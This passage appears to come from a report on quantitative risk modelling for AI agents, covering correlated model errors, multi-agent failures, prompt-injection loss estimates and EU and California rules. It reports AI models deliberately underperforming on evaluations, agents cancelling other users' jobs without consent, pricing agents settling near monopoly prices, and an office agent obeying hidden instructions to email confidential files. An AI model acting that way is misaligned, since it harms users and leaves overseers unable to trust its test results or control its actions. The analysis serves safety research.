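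Giving the reviewer the power to impose its own answer would solve that problem, but it would also let more of the reviewer's mistakes through. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) found that making this power depend on evidence spoiled far fewer right answers and kept most of the repairs. Simply letting the reviewer keep the answer, replace it or refer it to someone else was less dependable. Given that choice, a Qwen model stopped replacing right answers, but a Mistral model still replaced all 48.

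A reviewer's mistakes can also outlast the answer under review. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a team of agents worked on open mathematical problems and stored its verifier's criticisms in a shared memory. Some of the criticisms were wrong, and there were no known solutions to check them against. An error in such a memory can reach every agent that reads it, just as a coordinator's mistake can reach every worker in a star.

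## Shared weaknesses and conflicting incentives among many agents

Agents that never communicate can still fail together. They may all share the same weakness, or each may serve its own user in a way that leaves the whole group worse off. A model of how errors spread between agents misses both risks, because neither requires an error to spread.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose three agents separately check the same code, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for a shared reason, makes this far more likely. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, such a failure needs a cause and a coupling factor that exposes several components to that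 cause. For the checkers, the cause might be a type of fault that is rare in training data, and the coupling factor might be that all three run on the same model.

Engineers usually quantify this with Fleming's beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508. If each component fails with probability Q, a fraction β of that probability comes from shared events that disable the whole group, and the rest comes from independent failures. All n components fail if the shared event happens or if they all happen to fail separately:

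P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]^n

With Q = 10% and β = 20%, the shared part is 2% and the independent part is 8%. For three checkers, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.08³ = 2.05%, or about one fault in 49. Nearly all of this comes from the shared part, which does not depend on n, so a fourth checker would lower the figure only to 2.00%, and further checkers would hardly change it.

The model assumes that a shared event always disables the whole group. The alpha-factor model drops this assumption and gives a separate share to failures that involve exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. These shares are hard to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate and very little about common causes. Data on how often pairs fail together are not enough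 to determine the shares. If each pair of the three checkers misses the same 2.7% of faults, the share that all three miss could be anything from zero to 2.7%.

A company can measure the joint rate directly by planting 500 faults and counting how many get past all three checkers. If the rate is 2%, about ten should get through. But this test covers only the kinds of fault that the testers think to plant.

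### How often language models err together

Language models have many possible coupling factors, including overlapping training data and similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the figure cited earlier in the discussion of reviewers. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 33%. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, but so did accurate models from different developers, so the problem may grow as models improve.

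Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence related to another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are readings that a minority of people shared.

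Other tasks give similar or worse results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If Kohli's correlation of 0.39 also held for the three code checkers, β would be about 42%, and one fault in 24 would get past all three.

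Choosing models from different families helps, though less than one might expect. If two checkers miss faults with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to 15 models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They used two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activations. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share rose slightly. For two checkers that each miss 10% of faults, the same drop in correlation would cut joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each checker's miss rate to 7.5% instead would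 cut joint misses slightly more, so improving the checkers' accuracy should usually take priority over using different model families.

Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All of them got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.1–2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on few cases, and a mistake in the answer key would count as an error by every model, so the true excess may be smaller.

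A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to tell which.

### Equilibrium and joint optimum

The other source of group risk is the way agents' choices affect one another. Game theory describes such a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff that each gets from every combination of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own action. The joint optimum is the combination with the highest total payoff. The loss from letting players choose separately is often expressed as the price of anarchy:

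price of anarchy = total payoff at the joint optimum / total payoff at the worst equilibrium

Suppose two agents share a server, and each can either send its requests once or flood the server with duplicates. If neither floods, each completes three jobs an hour. If only one floods, it completes four and the other completes one. If both flood, each completes two. Each agent completes more jobs by flooding, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to flood. Together they then complete four jobs an hour instead of six. The ratio of the best possible total to the equilibrium total, called the price of anarchy, is 1.5.

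Agents can also lose output without being in equilibrium. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, let agents choose between two simulated servers, one that could complete six jobs per round and one that could complete two. In the final round, nine agents still had a job. If m of them chose the larger server and b the smaller, the number of completed jobs was:

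min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If seven agents use the larger server and two use the smaller one, they complete eight jobs. This split is an equilibrium, since no agent can improve its chance of success by switching alone. But in 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew the larger server was working again, all nine agents chose it every time and completed only six jobs. Any one of them could have raised its chance of success from two-thirds to certainty by switching to the smaller server.

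The nine agents had the same model and the same prompt, so none had a reason to switch that the others lacked. Greed does not explain their failure to switch, because a self-interested agent would have switched. If each had picked the smaller server at random with the equilibrium probability, about 19%, the group would have completed an average of 7.3 jobs. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents different numbers without saying what they were for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this spread the requests and increased the number of completed jobs, although each server's overall popularity hardly changed.

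A shared weakness can be an equilibrium, in which no firm gains by changing its choice alone. Each firm in a market may do best by using the most accurate adviser, even though the firms would do better as a group if each had its own, less accurate adviser. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that the price of anarchy in their model of such a market is at most 2, meaning that total welfare in equilibrium is at least half of the best possible.

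In some markets, regulators want the equilibrium outcome, and the danger is that agents will cooperate to avoid it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that pricing agents settled near the monopoly price in some configurations and at the competitive equilibrium in others. The outcome depended partly on how past prices were presented to them and whether they could see their rivals' prices. A test of one configuration may therefore give the wrong answer for another.

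### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) measured how a team can behave less safely than one of its members, even when all the agents have the same goal. In the study, Claude models had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

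The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the job among eight coders who could not contact one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on a different task.

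The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients and whether any tried to fix it. In a regression across all the sepsis runs, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. Adding the three behaviours to the regression reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of the original difference. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

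This kind of analysis cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap, since runs that included testing may have differed in other ways. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The experiments with different team structures are better evidence. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Peer review and group chat did not reliably help. All these results come from Claude models.

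### One agent per user

In the other study, *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent that served every user with a team that had one agent per user. The table shows results for teams whose agents could exchange messages. Scores for the computing budget and the software release are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic's score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

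| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

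These figures resemble a price of anarchy, but the researchers did not check whether the teams were in equilibrium, and some of the loss occurs even with a single agent. On the computing budget, the Opus 5 team lost 70% of the achievable value and a single agent lost 36%, so only about half of the team's loss came from splitting the work among agents.

The causes differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good group score can hide behaviour that users would object to.

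Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its context before it ordered in only 47–67% of runs. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, while a single agent without those instructions scored 84%. Neither change altered what the users wanted, so much of the loss came from poor procedures rather than incompatible goals.

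### Simulating a population

Neither study included more than 52 agents. For larger groups, analysts use agent-based simulation, a computer model of many simplified agents reacting to one another. The inputs are the number of agents, the rule each one follows, what each one can see, and the resources they share. As in other Monte Carlo simulations, the output is a distribution of results for the group, such as how often a queue stalls.

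The main difficulty is calibrating the simplified rules to match the behaviour of real agents. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They measured one agent's response by querying a small Mistral model 200 times for each combination of total contacts and contacts who had shared. The agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. A rule based only on the percentage of contacts who had shared mispredicted how far posts would spread, while a rule that also included the number of contacts predicted it well.

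The simple design contributed a lot to that success. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the researchers could measure their responses to every input that mattered. A working agent's context may contain thousands of words. The researchers also compared their predictions with simulations of language-model agents, not with agents in real use.

Calibration can also go out of date. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked agents whether they would give something to a partner they knew nothing about. The share that agreed rose from about 60% to 93% within days under the same model name. The direction of an effect, such as a bad report making agents less generous, was more stable.

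### From small groups to large populations

A safeguard that works among eight agents may do nothing among 8,000. Wu and Xiao predict this by separating how often a mechanism reaches a decision from how strongly an agent responds when it does:

effect in a population of N = Σ qⱼ(N)Δⱼ(N) + interactions

For each route j by which the mechanism works, qⱼ is the share of decisions the route reaches and Δⱼ is the resulting change in behaviour. In one simulation with fixed rules, an agent that had been treated badly warned four others at random. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions informed by a relevant warning fell from 75% to 1.3%, so the warnings had almost no effect even though each agent responded to them as before. Posting the warnings in a public record kept the share at about 93%.

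The population size at which private warnings fail is proportional to the number of agents each warning reaches multiplied by how long the warning lasts. Private warnings also failed among language-model agents in a larger group. Gossip about one bad actor led to ten sanctions in a group of eight, but to none in a group of 64, despite 945 opportunities.

The response Δ can also change with group size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini's strategies for sharing a common resource worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) warns that some risks appear only at intermediate sizes, so testing only the smallest and largest groups would miss them.

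A small simulation is a reasonable guide to a large population if the analyst can calculate how often each route will reach a decision at full size, has measured responses to prompts as they will look at that size, and has reason to think that the routes interact little. Common-cause estimates are easier to scale up. If a shared event disables every copy of a model 2% of the time, that rate is the same for three copies as for 3,000.

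### Which group risks have numbers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some without being worse for any. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where they should compete. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency.

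In one example of miscoordination, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, and they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in two. Each specialised model followed a sound rule, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

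The classification does not always identify the remedy. The personal assistants served users with different wishes, so their failures count as conflict, but making them read their messages fixed many of the failures. The classes also differ greatly in how well anyone can quantify them:

| Class of risk | Available estimates |
|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Failure rates and lost output in simulated tasks |
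| Conflict over a shared resource | Price of anarchy if the payoffs are known; loss compared with a single agent |
| Collusion on prices | Position between the competitive and monopoly price |
| Correlated failure | Beta factor, joint error rate, effective number of votes |
| Spread of errors | Contagion models fitted to planted errors |
| Selection for harmful traits | Simulations in which agents copy successful strategies |
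| Threats and extortion | Mostly descriptions, since the real payoffs are unknown |
| Emergent agency, where harmless agents form a group with dangerous abilities or goals | Descriptions and individual demonstrations |

Some classes have numbers, but mostly for test conditions rather than deployment. For the last two classes, an analyst can write a scenario for an event tree but would have to guess its probabilities.

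Who can collect the missing data depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers, including singular and federated governance. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, so it can plant faults, appoint a safety lead and test the whole team. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. Each can test its own agents, but the organisations must pool their records to estimate how often all the agents would fail together.

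In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company that deploys an agent there does not know how many of the other agents run on the same model, or how many will try to use the same resource at the same moment. Testing its own agent, however carefully, won't give it values for N, β or the payoffs.

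## How risk models guide evaluation and release decisions

A company cannot measure everything its risks depend on, so it has to choose what to test. A risk model lists the steps that lead to a harm, and sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain step could change the total estimated risk most. The company tests that step, updates the model with the result, and decides whether it now knows enough to release the agent.

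### Choosing the next test

Suppose a company is about to release an office agent that reads incoming documents and sends emails. An outsider could hide an instruction in a document, the agent could obey it by emailing out a confidential file, and the outgoing-mail filter could fail to stop the message. The company expects the agent to meet 100 such instructions a year. It thinks the agent will obey 10% of them and that the filter misses 20% of confidential files. If each leak costs €50,000, the expected annual loss is:

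100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × €50,000 = €100,000

Having staff approve every attachment would prevent almost all leaks but cost the company €150,000 a year, so on these figures it isn't worth doing. The table shows what happens when each input varies across its plausible range while the other two stay fixed.

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions met in a year | 100 | 70 to 140 | €70,000 to €140,000 |
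| Share that the agent obeys | 10% | 2.5% to 40% | €25,000 to €400,000 |
| Share of files that the filter misses | 20% | 15% to 25% | €75,000 to €125,000 |

Doubling any input doubles the loss, so the inputs differ only in how uncertain they are. If they are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up:

Var(ln loss) = Var(ln n) + Var(ln b) + Var(ln m)

Here n, b and m are the three inputs, in order. If the ranges all cover the same number of standard deviations, each variance is proportional to the square of ln(top/bottom), and the agent's obedience accounts for 91% of the total variance. It is also the only input that could raise the loss above €150,000 by itself.

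The value of information is how much a test improves the decision on average. Suppose the company believes there is an 80% chance that the agent obeys 2.5% of hidden instructions and a 20% chance that it obeys 40%, which gives the average of 10%. If the company knew the true figure was 40%, it would pay for approvals and save €400,000 − €150,000 = €250,000 a year. A test that settled the question would be worth 0.2 × €250,000 = €50,000 in the first year.

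Thirty staged runs, each with a hidden instruction, would almost settle whether the agent obeys 2.5% or 40% of such instructions. An agent that obeys 2.5% has a 99.9% chance of obeying fewer than five of the thirty, while one that obeys 40% has a 99.8% chance of obeying five or more. If the agent obeyed one, the company would lower its estimate of the loss to about €25,000 and release the agent without approvals. If it obeyed twelve, the company would raise the estimate to €400,000 and pay for approvals.

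Testing the mail filter could not change the decision, however accurate the test. Even if the filter missed 25% of files, the expected loss would be €125,000, still less than the cost of approvals. The test might help the company decide whether to buy a better filter.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. If the agent met 140 instructions and the filter missed 25% of files, the loss would be €175,000, so testing both inputs could be useful even if testing either one alone would not be. Once the company has tested the agent, however, even the most extreme values of the other two inputs cannot reverse the decision.

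Murray and colleagues, whose SaferAI models estimate damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, use a similar rule to save effort. They don't ask experts how much AI would help with steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Raising the success rate of such a step to 100% would increase the total estimated damage by no more than 18%.

The nine cyber models have no equivalent of the obedience rate. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors in them (attackers, attempts, success and damage) contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Tests of an AI model do not measure either directly, so much of the uncertainty would remain even with better evaluations.

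Evaluations may understate what an AI system can do, either because testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. This can affect the whole risk model at once, and Murray and colleagues expect that it would influence the results more than any other input if a model included it. If the office agent recognises the staged runs as tests, thirty good results may be weak evidence of what it will do at work.

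### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

Researchers can easily test the office agent's obedience directly, but they can't run an experiment in which a criminal gang attacks some hospitals with an AI model's help and others without it. SaferAI's method therefore uses scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence.

Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. They wanted realistic tasks that a program could mark and that they could rank by difficulty, including some that the best models could not yet solve. They chose Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took. For BountyBench, they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, then combined the results by giving each task points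 for its place in each ranking.

They then chose five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. For each task, they asked the experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step using an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The answers give five points on a curve, and interpolation fills the gaps between them.

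Suppose a gang completes a step 30% of the time without AI. The experts raise this to 40% if the gang uses a model that can solve the easiest 20% of the tasks, and to 60% if the model can solve the easiest 70%. A new model solves 45% of the tasks, halfway between the two, so interpolating between the experts' estimates gives 50%. If nothing else changes, the whole attack is 1.67 times as likely to succeed as it was without AI.

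This calculation assumes that a model that solves 45% of the tasks can solve the easiest 45%, but real models may fail an easy task and solve a harder one. The ranking is also imperfect, because people may take a long time on a task that is tedious but not difficult.

A more serious problem is that the tasks may not test the skill that matters. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people. Yet the largest increase in damage in the cyber models, for phishing by hobbyists, depends mainly on what the simulated experts inferred about a model's ability to write convincing emails. These experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable model, although they were told that it could also solve all the easier tasks.

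Real-world success also depends on factors outside the test. A defender may notice a failed attempt and close the route, while a model working on a puzzle can usually try again. The calculation assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the developer's safeguards do not lower the estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past those safeguards. The curve also stops at the hardest task, so two models that solve every task get the same estimate, even if one is far more capable.

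*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants broadly agreed that evaluators should build benchmarks for particular risk scenarios. Existing benchmarks can indicate that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. The paper describes expert judgement as partly a substitute for missing evaluations, and this applies to the curve above.

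Uplift studies provide more direct evidence by comparing novices who attempt a task with an AI model to novices who attempt it without one. These studies are expensive, soon go out of date, and can measure only existing models. But if one showed that novices using a model completed a step 35% of the time, when the experts had predicted 50%, the researchers would have a reason to lower the curve.

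### Working forwards to a total and backwards to a threshold

SaferAI's method starts with scenarios and estimates how much damage they would cause. To compare the result with a limit on overall risk, an analyst has to decide how much of the limit to give to each scenario. Suppose a regulator will tolerate €1 billion a year in damage from AI-assisted ransomware, and the analyst believes that the modelled scenario accounts for a tenth of that damage. The scenario's limit is then €100 million a year. If the scenario actually accounts for a twentieth, that limit would allow total damage of €2 billion a year.

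Participants at the workshop also objected that a total built from chosen scenarios leaves out all other scenarios, so many current estimates are lower bounds. These estimates are still useful for comparing safeguards, but a regulator who wants assurance that a system is safe needs an upper bound.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose starting from the threshold and using a Bayesian network to find what would cause a system to cross it. The office agent provides a simple version. If the company will tolerate one leak a year, then:

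100 × b × 0.2 ≤ 1, so b ≤ 5%

The agent is allowed to obey at most 5% of hidden instructions. By the rule of three, the company can show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit if it obeys none in 60 staged runs. If the company uses the pessimistic ends of the other two ranges (140 instructions and a 25% miss rate), the limit drops to 2.9% and the test requires 105 runs.

With a full network, the analyst compares the risk at each level of ability with the limit. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 0.1% if a new model's hacking ability is low, 1% if it is medium and 10% if it is high. If the limit is 2%, medium is the highest acceptable level.

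The answer also depends on defences. If defenders learned to stop nine in ten of these attacks, the yearly chance at high ability would fall to 1%, which is within the limit. A capability threshold is therefore valid only for the defences the analyst assumed, and needs revising when those defences change.

The two approaches share much of their mathematics, since SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks. SaferAI models particular attacks in detail, while Jackson and colleagues want a network that covers the wider contest between attackers and defenders. The probabilities for such a network are hard to supply. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination of causes, unless the analyst simplifies. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and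 colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold.

The tolerable level of risk is a social choice that neither method determines. Jackson and colleagues point out that the people exposed to AI-assisted attacks have little control over the companies and governments that make that choice.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises its commitments. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk agree to model each such risk (Measure 3.3), estimate it (Measure 3.4), evaluate the model, and monitor it after release. They must also set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. They report their assessment to the EU's AI Office before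 putting the model on the market, and report serious incidents afterwards.

According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the estimate should cover likelihood and severity, and the modelling should inform the design of evaluations. The company followed this procedure in outline with its office agent. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the Code does not define the state of the art for risk modelling and that experts have no consensus on what it is. Two developers could therefore both claim to comply while using models of very different quality.

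California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers of large models must be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must publish a safety framework and, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), update it every year. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, they must also send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* lists civil penalties for violations.

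*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a catastrophic risk under SB 53 as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency, so Jackson and colleagues seem to overstate the law when they describe it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

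### Numbers in developers' documents

Developers' own thresholds contain few numbers. Jackson and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of leading companies and found that most describe a dangerous capability in words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The numbers that do appear mostly measure cost, time or damage. Magic's cyber threshold is a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. One of Meta's thresholds refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams at least a month to find. xAI defines a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity, but a later version dropped the figure. The cyber thresholds generally don't state how likely a harm must be before the company acts.

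Developers published numbers about their models' behaviour in 2026. OpenAI released forecast and observed rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic reported how many of 481 million transcripts showed Claude getting into outside systems. A risk model could use these numbers as inputs, but they are not estimates of the probability or cost of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* likewise found that the industry's thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

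### Checking the model itself

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no such records exist for catastrophes that have never happened. Waiting for one isn't an option, because the risk model is meant to help prevent it. Some parts of the model can still be checked against data, because they concern events that happen often enough to be counted.

Suppose the company tests its office agent, estimates that it obeys 2.5% of hidden instructions, and releases it. The model predicts that in the first year the agent will meet 100 such instructions, obey two or three, and leak a file about once every two years. If the logs show that the agent obeyed ten, the company should reject the estimate, because at a rate of 2.5% the agent would obey ten or more in only about one year in 3,600. If the company counted only leaks, it might miss the error, because there is an 11% chance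 that the filter would have stopped all ten files.

Calibration is a broader check. Of the events a forecaster gives a 10% probability, about one in ten should happen. Good calibration on minor events is some evidence that a model's builders know their subject, but it is weaker evidence that they can forecast catastrophes if those come about in other ways.

Forecasts are better evidence if forecasters record them before the results are known. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions about the results of uplift studies. One of their models predicts a large rise in the number of double-extortion ransomware attacks (which both steal and encrypt data) per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. They expect firms that track such attacks to be able to see the rise. The absence of a rise would count against the model, but a rise would not prove that AI was the cause, because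 defences and criminal tactics are changing too.

A second team can also check a risk model by building its own model of the same risk. Reviewers who see a finished model may anchor on its figures, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own expert reviews. Participants at the workshop favoured using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models disagree about the total risk but rank the same safeguard first, a company can act on the ranking. Agreement is weaker evidence if both teams relied on the same incident reports or the same language model. Murray and colleagues found that switching between two similar benchmarks changed their simulated experts' estimates by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the method is consistent, but both sets of estimates could still share the same error.

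Incidents should also lead to revisions of risk models. Jackson and colleagues recount a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used its AI to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. Any risk model that assumed such a campaign needed an expert had to change. A useful test is to give a risk model only the information available before an incident and check whether it assigns the incident a high probability.

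The workshop participants recommended keeping a list of every assumption and the evidence for it, to make revision easier. They generally thought events such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack should trigger updates, not just the calendar. A yearly update like California's can be slow for this field. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between updates.

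Some participants wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Publishing the models in full could help attackers, so many participants preferred to share general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

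### False precision and tuning to the threshold

Critics of numerical risk models argue that precise figures make guesses look like measurements. Some workshop participants feared that more detailed models would make this worse. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current models assume that the inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

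A numerical threshold also gives developers a reason to adjust their estimates. If the company with the office agent lowered each of its three original estimates by a fifth, the expected loss would fall from €100,000 to about €51,000. All three would still be within their plausible ranges, so a reviewer would find it hard to object to any single change.

Defenders reply that a company that refuses to write down an estimate still makes one, but nobody can correct it. For example, approvals for the office agent are worth their cost if it obeys more than 15% of hidden instructions. A company that saves money by releasing the agent without approvals is acting as if the true figure were lower.

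The defenders are right that leaving out the numbers does not remove the guesswork. But the critics' objection matters when a small change in the total would decide whether a model is released. The workshop paper suggests using conservative assumptions and upper bounds to enforce a threshold, while a rough estimate may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first.

Tuning is harder if the company commits to its inputs and decision rule before it sees the results. It could record its ranges for all three inputs, have an outside reviewer sign off on them, and state that it will require approvals if the agent obeys five or more of the thirty hidden instructions. If the agent obeys six, the company can still argue that the test was unfair, but it cannot quietly change the filter's miss rate to make the total acceptable.
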